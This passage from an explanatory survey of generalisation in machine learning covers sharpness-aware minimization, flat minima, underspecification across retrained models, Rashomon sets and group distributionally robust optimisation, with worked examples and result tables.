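| WideResNet, AutoAugment, 1,800 passes | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| Shake-Shake, AutoAugment | 1.9% | 1.6% | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet, basic | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |

Another PyramidNet trained with SAM reached 10.3% error on CIFAR-100, which Foret and colleagues believed to be a record for training without additional data. These results measure held-out accuracy, and the theorem behind SAM also concerns data from a single source. It bounds the loss on new data by the worst training loss within radius ρ of the weights $w$, plus a term that grows with $\|w\|^2/\rho^2$.

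### What SAM selects

SAM could improve accuracy for reasons other than flatness. In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) plotted the loss around a network during training and compared SAM's second gradient with the direction of the highest loss nearby. The second gradient matched that direction better than the ordinary gradient did, but often not closely. In a simulation, taking more uphill steps before computing the final gradient sometimes made the match worse, which may explain why SAM with several uphill steps performs worse than expected.

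SAM nevertheless tends to lower the curvature. In Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, the main result concerns minima at which SAM's updates do not drive the weights away. Under several simplifying assumptions, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at such a minimum is at most

$$\left(\frac{b\,\Gamma}{2\rho\eta^2}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $\eta$ the step size and $\Gamma$ a bound on the size of the gradient. Because of the cube root, doubling ρ lowers this limit by only 21%, while doubling the step size lowers it by 37%. Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, and those with a larger ρ consistently had a smaller top eigenvalue. But test accuracy could fall when ρ became too large, even though the solutions were flatter.

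*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) examines which features SAM uses. SAM and gradient descent end up with the same boundary for a linear classifier, but they differ when the weight on each feature is a product of two trained weights, one per layer. Moon and colleagues train such a model on one example with feature values of 1 and 2, and gradient descent comes to rely on the larger feature. In a version of SAM that moves every weight by the same amount ρ, a feature's weights grow if they start above ρ and shrink to zero if they start below it. With ρ = 1 and starting weights of 1.5 for the smaller feature and 0.5 for the larger, SAM keeps only the smaller feature. If the weights for both features start at 1.5, SAM comes to rely on the larger one. The feature SAM relies on in this example therefore depends on the starting weights, and so on the random seed, unlike with gradient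 descent.

The standard version of SAM ends at the same solution as gradient descent in this model if its training loss reaches zero, but earlier in training it relies more on the smaller features and gradually moves to the larger ones. Stopping training before then may therefore give a solution that gradient descent would not have given. Whether this helps after a shift in the data depends on which feature is the shortcut. The model is far simpler than a real network and the radius of 1 is much larger than usual, but Moon and colleagues also report experiments on real data that agree with their theory.

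### Flatness as volume

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights instead of returning one solution. The resulting distribution, the posterior, gives more probability to weights with a lower training loss. A region of weights can therefore have a high total probability because its loss is very low or because it contains many weights that are nearly as good as its best ones. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this exact for neural networks and similar models. In the form given by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, the weight $Z_n$ of a region around a solution $u$ after $n$ examples satisfies

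$$-\log Z_n \approx n\,\ell_n(u)+\lambda(u)\log n,$$

where $\ell_n(u)$ is the average training loss at $u$ (the negative log-likelihood) and $\lambda(u)$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Physicists call a quantity of this form a free energy, and the region with the lowest value dominates.

With $n$ examples, the weights that count are roughly those whose loss is within $1/n$ of the lowest in the region, and their volume shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\lambda}$. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, while directions that leave the loss unchanged add nothing. In the model with weights $u$ and $v$, the loss rises across the curve $uv=1$ but not along it, so λ is ½. Moving along the curve from weights of 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 changes the volume by a constant factor but doesn't change λ. The complexity term therefore avoids the objection of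 Dinh and colleagues, although it measures something different from curvature.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 5, as if ten fewer directions raised the loss. The log-odds in favour of the simple solution are then $5\log n-0.01n$, so the simple solution is favoured until $n$ reaches just under 4,200, and the complex one is favoured after that.

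| Examples | Complexity advantage | Loss disadvantage | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.5 | 10 | about 45 billion to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,000 | 41.5 | 40 | about 4 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,500 | 42.1 | 45 | about 19 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 5,000 | 42.6 | 50 | about 1,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which could move the switch by several hundred examples. The preference is also unstable near the switch. If the difference in loss between the two solutions has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples, its total over 4,170 examples has a standard deviation of about 6.5. Samples one standard deviation to either side then favour opposite solutions, each by roughly 600 to 1. Far from the switch, the preference stays the same across fresh samples, but at 1,000 examples the preferred solution is the worse one.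 Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution may be a shortcut that follows the designers' intentions on most training inputs and fails elsewhere.

This account describes the posterior, and gradient descent need not follow it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one case in which training did something similar. Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The networks first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one that had memorised the training problems. The simpler solution was the one that generalised, so a low λ does not by itself indicate a shortcut.

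### A flat solution that fails

Even perfect flatness does not guarantee a low loss on new data. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) proves this for convex losses, where plain gradient descent is known to do well. Its construction resembles the earlier problem with 10 million coin tosses, in which tails set the corresponding weights to zero, but adds one weight that is never set to zero. The loss is half the square of the amount by which the remaining vector's length exceeds 0.1.

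After 20 examples, some positions will have come up tails every time. Putting a weight of 1 on one of them gives a flat solution, whose training loss stays at zero when the weights move by up to 0.1 in any direction. But a new example has heads in that position half the time, so the expected loss is about 0.20. A sharp solution puts 0.1 on the weight that always counts and zero on the others. Any increase in that weight raises the training loss immediately, but the solution has zero loss on every possible example.

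The solution is flat only because no training example tests the weight it relies on. Redrawing the sample here can raise the loss across the whole flat region instead of just shifting the loss surface slightly.

The same problem also has good flat solutions, such as the zero vector, so a sensible algorithm might still find one. Schliserman and colleagues therefore construct further problems in which gradient descent on the worst nearby loss reaches a bad flat solution. SAM can also fail, and it may not even reach a flat solution. They use algorithmic stability to prove upper bounds on the expected loss of both methods. When the number of steps equals the number of examples $n$, the bound is of order $1/n$ for plain gradient descent and $1/n+r^2n$ for the sharpness-aware methods, where $r$ is the radius. At 10,000 examples and a radius of 0.05, the extra term is 25, which is too large for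 the bound to give a useful guarantee.

These are worst cases with special losses and step sizes, and the number of weights grows exponentially with the sample size. They rule out a general guarantee that flatter solutions do better on new data, but they don't show that SAM usually does worse than gradient descent. SAM's gains on CIFAR suggest that it often does better.

### Sharpness and accuracy in trained networks

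Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether flatter solutions have lower test error in larger networks. They measured adaptive sharpness on the training data and computed its rank correlation with test error. This correlation is the share of pairs of networks in which the sharper network has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. It would be close to 1 if flatter networks almost always had lower test error.

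| Networks | Correlation, same source | Correlation, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | near zero or negative | near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image classifiers, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | no useful relation | consistently negative |
| 50 BERT language models that differ only in seed | at most 0.04 | at most 0.04 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure | no clear trend |
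| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | as low as −0.68 | no clear trend |

The negative correlation for CLIP means that sharper networks did better on shifted data, such as sketches of the objects in ImageNet photographs. Step size may explain this. CLIP learned from a much larger collection of images before fine-tuning. Smaller fine-tuning steps preserve more of what it learned, which helps on unfamiliar images, and they also tend to lead to sharper solutions. Sharpness thus tracked step size, which can improve or reduce performance depending on the case.

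Among the ResNets trained with the same image augmentation, flatter networks had lower test error, but this relation disappeared in comparisons between networks trained with different augmentation. A flatness penalty might therefore still help when the rest of the training setup stays fixed, which is how Foret and colleagues tested SAM. Measuring sharpness seems much less likely to identify the best of several differently trained networks.

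### Averaging weights along a training run

Another way to reach flat regions is to average the weights that a single training run visits. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) first trains a network normally, then continues with fairly large steps and saves the weights at regular intervals. If it saves the weights every $c$ steps from step $m$ onwards, it returns

$$w_{\text{SWA}}=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}w_{m+ic},$$

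in the notation of *SelfReg* (2021). Suppose the run moves around in a valley with loss $\frac12w^2$ and visits −0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2. The average loss at these points is 0.0375, but the average weight is 0, where the loss is also 0. This works because all the points lie in one valley. Unlike bagging, the method yields a single network, so it makes predictions no more expensive.

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to distribution shift. SWAD saves the weights after every step instead of at intervals. Saving begins when the loss on held-out images from the training sources first stops falling, and ends when that loss clearly rises. Cha and colleagues trained networks on several kinds of image and tested them on a kind absent from training, for example sketches when the training images were photographs, paintings and cartoons. They followed the rules of DomainBed,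 a standard benchmark for such tests.

| Image collection | Ordinary training | SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 70.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 46.5% |
| Average | 63.3% | 66.9% |

The best earlier methods averaged 65.3%. SWAD's solutions on PACS were also flatter than those of ordinary training, SWA and SAM. As evidence that flatness explains the improvement, Cha and colleagues report that two popular methods of mixing training images, which ignore flatness, did not help on the unseen kinds of image. But weight averaging also removes much of the random variation between training steps, which could improve accuracy whether or not flatness matters. The experiments with CLIP also make it hard to attribute better accuracy to flatness alone.

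Cha and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error at a new source. It is the sum of the worst training loss within a small distance of the weights, half the average divergence between the sources, and a sampling term. The divergence does not depend on the weights, so finding a flatter solution cannot reduce it. For the two-feature learner, a bound of this kind would include a divergence term of 0.85, the fall in the shortcut's accuracy from 95% to 10%. Added to the shortcut's ordinary error of 5%, this term already allows an error of 90%, the shortcut's actual error after the shift.

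In the thermometer example, a preference for low curvature cannot distinguish weights of 1 and 1 from weights of 2 and 0, because the squared loss of a linear model has the same curvature at every weight vector. The straight line between the two solutions runs along the flattest direction of the loss surface. Moving from the correct pair to the other adds only 0.002 to the expected squared error in the first building but 2 in the second.

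## Google's retraining experiments

The choice between thermometer weights of 1 and 1 and weights of 2 and 0 is an example of underspecification, in which many solutions have about the same held-out accuracy and arbitrary details of training determine which one is learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) tested for this in practical systems by training each one repeatedly and changing little more than the seed.

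The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or $D$ separately. For example, the rate is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 and $D$ = 10 and when β = 0.6 and $D$ = 2. Both versions fit the early data, but at the peak 15% of the population is infected at once if $D$ is 10, and only 1.5% if $D$ is 2. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

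Nobody can list all the equally good solutions of a large network, so the researchers sampled some by retraining the network. They confirmed that the retrained copies had nearly equal held-out results and then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that held-out accuracy doesn't measure. A stress test might use unfamiliar inputs or measure accuracy separately for each group of patients.

### Images, patients and sentences

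For ImageNet, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on another 300 million images, 30 times, varying the seed and the method of initializing the new weights. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The four kinds of corruption are at their highest strength, and ObjectNet contains images of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

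| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. The extra training data made BiT more accurate on every test but did not remove the variation.

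The medical evidence is mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 of these photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain this for three of the four types tested, and the fourth had a p-value of 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance, so this evidence is weak.

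The researchers also trained 15 networks to predict kidney injury from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. Scores on held-out data ranged from 34.6 to 36.6, where 100 is perfect. To test whether the networks relied on hospital routine, the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. The changes also reversed decisions in two networks that differed only in their seed, but mostly for different patients or times in each network.

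To test language models, Google's researchers trained five copies of BERT, which Google released in 2018, from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task. On a task that involved working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the models differed in how strongly their tendency to link an occupation with women correlated with the actual share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on this task and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a task that scored the similarity of sentences. More accurate models did not rely noticeably more on gender.

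Linear models can be underspecified too. Many genetic variants are almost interchangeable as predictors, so analysts usually keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from British data, each with a different selection of variants. The models performed about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

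### Always the same mistake, or a different one each time

A system may use a shortcut because it raises held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph. A network that ignored the marks would therefore score lower on held-out photographs, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same defect.

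In an underspecified failure, a solution without the shortcut scores just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Retrained copies can then behave differently after the data shifts. In the two-feature learner, the 95% shortcut roughly matches the structural case and the 81% shortcut roughly matches the underspecified one.

Whether a failure is structural affects how much accuracy would be lost by correcting it. Ignoring the ink marks would lower held-out accuracy, whereas a kidney network trained without the time of day matched the original's held-out performance in a preliminary test. However, identical mistakes in every copy don't prove that a failure is structural. Retraining with different seeds finds only some of the equally good solutions, so it may keep producing the same shortcut even when an equally accurate alternative exists.

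### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already fine-tuned the same trained BERT 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their held-out accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

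One shortcut on MNLI is to answer "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. McCoy and colleagues tested the 100 copies on HANS, which contains pairs where this rule gives the wrong answer. The table shows the copies' accuracy on these pairs, with an example of each type. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Type of pair | Example of a false inference | Lowest | Average | Highest |
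|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | The nurse thanked the pilot → The pilot thanked the nurse | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse near the pilot saw the cook → The cook saw the pilot | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The nurse saw the cook who the pilot thanked → The cook saw the pilot | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The nurse saw the pilot and the cook → The pilot saw the cook | 12% | 45% | 72% |
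| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot → The nurse thanked the pilot | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types | | 5% | 28% | 55% |

Every copy failed on passives, while success on the other types depended heavily on the seed. The average was below 50% for every type, so the copies tended to use the shortcut. Across all five types, even the best copy was barely better than guessing.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a result by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that did relatively well and those that failed also lie in different valleys of the loss. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end in any of many equally attractive minima. They suggest either giving the model stronger built-in preferences or adding training sentences that cover more grammatical constructions.

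### How much of the variation is noise

Equally good copies can also seem to differ in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best copy beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The copies that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their higher scores on the first half came from chance on those particular images.

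The reason is that errors on different images are almost independent across seeds. For example, 36.2% of the copies classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence predicts that 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. If a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of the copies misclassify image $i$, independent errors give the accuracy on $n$ images a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

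For CIFAR-10, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.149 points observed. Jordan estimates that with unlimited test images, the standard deviation would be 0.033 points.

This holds only if training is long enough. After four passes through the data instead of 64, the underlying standard deviation was 0.52 points. Fine-tuning can also be an exception. Jordan estimates a standard deviation of 2.08 points for the large version of BERT on a small data set, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version.

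A shift in the test data also makes the copies differ in accuracy. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated an underlying standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches. Independent errors on a finite test set can't explain the much larger spreads in the earlier experiments either. On 50,000 pixelated images, such errors would give the ResNet-50 copies a standard deviation below 0.2 points, but it was 2.4. On 1,000 sentence pairs, they could give at most 1.6 points, but the BERT copies had a standard deviation of 17 points on swapped roles. Jordan's reply is convincing for held-out accuracy, but his results support the claim that equally accurate copies can differ after a shift.

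### When shifted accuracy follows held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy would still be a good guide if models that score higher at the training source also score higher elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that this is often true. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted accuracy at a new source against held-out accuracy. After a rescaling that stretches the values near 0 and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in accuracy at the new source that the line explains.

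| Training source | New source | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new test set made in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

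Models were usually less accurate on data from the new source, but their accuracy ranking stayed nearly the same. In the CIFAR-10 tests, changing the amount of training data, the length of training or the regularisation moved a model along the line relating accuracy on the original source to accuracy on the new one, instead of away from it.

The relation was much weaker for some artificial corruptions, especially random Gaussian noise, and for images of breast tissue from a new hospital. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation, so the random seed was not its only cause.

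These results are compatible with the retraining experiments because Miller and colleagues compared models with a wide range of held-out accuracies. Suppose shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across such models, and a linear fit to held-out accuracy explains 99% of the variance. The remaining standard deviation is 15 × √0.01 = 1.5 points, which is small compared with the differences between good and bad models but could be most of the difference between two copies with equal held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy can therefore help reject poor models even when it can't help choose among the best ones.

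*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and nuisance features can be enough to reverse this relation, so that higher held-out accuracy goes with lower accuracy after a shift. For example, a classifier might memorise wrong labels by putting weight on features that barely vary in the training source. With more data, it could learn the real pattern better and also memorise more wrong labels. Its held-out accuracy would rise, but it would make more errors on data from a source where those features vary widely.

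### The set of near-optimal solutions

An analyst can report all the solutions that fit about equally well instead of just one. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, following Breiman. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as every solution whose training error, including any penalty, is within ε of the lowest possible. Typically, ε is 1 to 3 percentage points.

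The set can be stable even if the choice of a single solution is not. Changing $K$ of the $n$ training examples changes the error rate of any solution by at most $K/n$. A solution's error can rise by that much while the lowest possible error falls by the same amount, so every member of the old set stays within

$$\varepsilon+\frac{2K}{n}$$

of the new best. With the 81% shortcut, the two-feature learner's choice often changes with a fresh sample, but at a tolerance of 10 points both features belong to the set in about 99% of samples.

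Hsu and colleagues modified 6% of the examples in four data sets and found that more than 80% of the models remained. When they modified 2%, the old and new sets of models were nearly identical. These results are less impressive because they widened the tolerance by $2K/n$, which is 12 percentage points for a 6% change. At that tolerance, the theorem already guarantees that every original model survives, so the 80% probably measures the overlap between the old and new sets.

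They also prove that solutions within ε/2 of the best at one source stay within ε of the best after a small shift. The shift may change how common different inputs are, but not how labels depend on inputs, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence must be at most $\varepsilon^2/8$. Such a shift moves at most ε/4 of the probability, or 1% for a tolerance of 4 points, which is far less than moving to a new hospital would. The best achievable accuracy may also fall after the shift, so staying close to it doesn't guarantee good accuracy.

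### Choosing among equally accurate solutions

Held-out accuracy gives little reason to prefer one solution in the set to another. A larger held-out sample could reveal tiny differences, but the slightly more accurate solution might be the one that fails after a shift. Choosing between them therefore requires information that the usual training and testing procedure doesn't supply.

Stress tests can help an analyst choose among copies of a model, provided that the tests match the intended use. In the language experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a copy that passes one test may fail another. An analyst who picks the best of many copies should also check it on fresh stress-test examples, because it may have done well by chance. Even the best of 100 copies may not be good enough, as the BERT copies show.

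Constraints can rule out unwanted solutions in advance. In the epidemic example, a patient study showing that people stay infectious for ten days would establish that β is 0.2. D'Amour and colleagues expect that a suitable constraint need not lower held-out accuracy when the failure comes from underspecification. Their expectation seems right if some equally accurate solution satisfies the constraint, but the analyst has to know which constraint to impose.

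Averaging avoids the choice and can make the results more consistent. For *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), Ley, Tang and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets, changing only the starting weights. Networks with similar accuracy could give conflicting explanations of which features mattered for the same person's result, and averaging several networks brought the explanations closer together. But as with bagging, a vote repeats any mistake that most of the solutions make. The BERT copies were right on 19% of the swapped-role pairs on average, so a majority vote could be right on at most 38% of them.

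New seeds may keep leading to the same shortcut, so another approach is to look for different solutions deliberately. In 2021, Teney and colleagues proposed training several models together and penalizing them if their outputs respond to the inputs in the same way. The penalty pushes the models to use different features, which makes it more likely that at least one avoids the shortcut.

The analyst still needs evidence to identify that model, though sometimes a little is enough. Suppose one tissue classifier is 95% accurate at the new hospital and another is guessing. On 20 labelled images from different patients there, the accurate classifier would get at least 17 right about 98% of the time, while the guessing one would do so about 0.1% of the time.

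## Training for the worst group or for every environment

A training sample often contains a few examples on which a shortcut fails, and a learner can use them to decide which solution to prefer. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) with Waterbirds, a set of images they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of these images. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

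Bird type and background define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is a solution's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues also formed groups in two existing data sets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. The other data set is MultiNLI, the sentence pairs on which McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT. In these pairs, words such as "never" are a sign of contradiction. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word and have a first sentence that implies the second.

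### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group DRO chooses the weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w\ \max_{g}\ L_g(w),$$

where $L_g(w)$ is the average training loss in group $g$. The imaginary opponent of robust optimisation may change how common each group is, but not the examples within a group. The average loss over any mixture of groups is at most the loss of the worst group, so the solution is protected against every change in proportions. The learner needs a group label for each training example but not for new ones.

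Group labels give group DRO information that other forms of DRO lack. With the 95% shortcut, the two-feature learner kept the shortcut under DRO at every radius. But if the analyst puts the examples on which the shortcut is wrong in a separate group, the error rate in that group is 100% for the shortcut and 20% for the core feature, so group DRO picks the core feature.

The algorithm adjusts the group weights and the network in turn:

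1. Give every group the same weight $q_g$.
2. Compute each group's average loss $L_g$.
3. Multiply each $q_g$ by $e^{\nu L_g}$, where ν is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose one of four groups has a loss of 2, the other three each have a loss of 0.1, and ν is 0.1. The worst group's weight rises from 25% to 29% after one round, and would reach 69% after ten if the losses stayed the same. As the network improves on that group, the weight moves to whichever group now has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues use small batches instead of whole groups, which adds less than 5% to the training time. For convex losses, they prove that the gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest achievable value shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps.

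### Why the method needs strong regularisation

The table compares ordinary training with group DRO on test data. The average accuracies use the group proportions of the training data.

| Data and regularisation | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
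| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, the networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Ordinary training had already brought the loss of the worst training group close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting. Group DRO changed worst-group test accuracy little on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it was 17 points higher than ordinary training on Waterbirds.

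A strong weight penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every example, so the training objective affects which ones it gets wrong. The researchers multiplied the usual weight penalty by 10,000 on Waterbirds and by 1,000 on CelebA. Ordinary training then did poorly on the rare groups, and its accuracy on the worst training group of Waterbirds fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept that accuracy at 97.5%, and most of it carried over to test images. Stronger penalties did not help BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

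Regularisation hardly affects average accuracy because the rare groups are small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so raising accuracy on them from 60% to 86% adds only 0.3 points to the average. A network can memorise those 56 images without learning anything that helps it classify new images of waterbirds on land, and its errors on them will barely lower the average.

A simpler remedy is to give each group the same total weight throughout training. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and group DRO after tuning all three for worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

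| Data | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Weighting the groups equally achieved most of the gain on the two image collections but failed on MultiNLI, where some groups are harder to fit than others. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always leads to the group DRO solution, but finding it requires solving the group DRO problem first. Such weights may not exist for neural networks.

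The researchers tuned on validation data with group labels, which for Waterbirds they made more balanced than the training data. They note that a skewed validation set would make tuning noisier. Training for the worst group can still help when the group labels are imperfect. In one test on CelebA, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

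### When reweighting changes nothing

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that the failure without strong regularisation extends to every method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, including methods that change the weights during training, such as group DRO. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is their name for ordinary training.

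In a linear model trained with the squared loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the model's parameters. Reweighting the examples changes the size of these multiples, but not the directions in which the parameters can move. If the model has more parameters than training examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable from a given starting point fits all the labels. Every reweighting method that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at that solution.

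A simplified version of Waterbirds shows what this means for a new image. It has 100 photographs, of which 95 show a bird on its usual background and 5 are exceptions. The label is 1 or −1. The bird's shape is a feature equal to half the label. The background is a feature equal to the label in the usual photographs and to minus the label in the exceptions. Each photograph also has its own feature, equal to 5 in that photograph and 0 in all others, to represent details found only there.

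When the weights start at zero, every reweighting method that fits all 100 labels ends with a weight of 0.52 on shape and 0.53 on background. Each method fits the exceptions by memorising their individual details. A new exception has different details, so for a label of 1 the output is ½ × 0.52 − 0.53 = −0.27, which has the wrong sign.

The table also shows the result of adding a penalty of 10 times the sum of the squared weights. Each entry is the output for a new exception with label 1, so a positive number means a correct prediction.

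| Training method | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| Equal total weight on usual photographs and exceptions | −0.27 | 0.01 |
| Group DRO | −0.27 | −0.02 |

The penalty discourages memorising, so the weights on the examples begin to matter. It also shrinks every model weight, which makes the outputs small, but a classifier uses only their sign.

Group DRO still fails here because it relies on training losses. It raises the weight on the exceptions only until both groups have the same training loss, and the memorised details make the exceptions look easier than they are. Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem on Waterbirds. With the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest.

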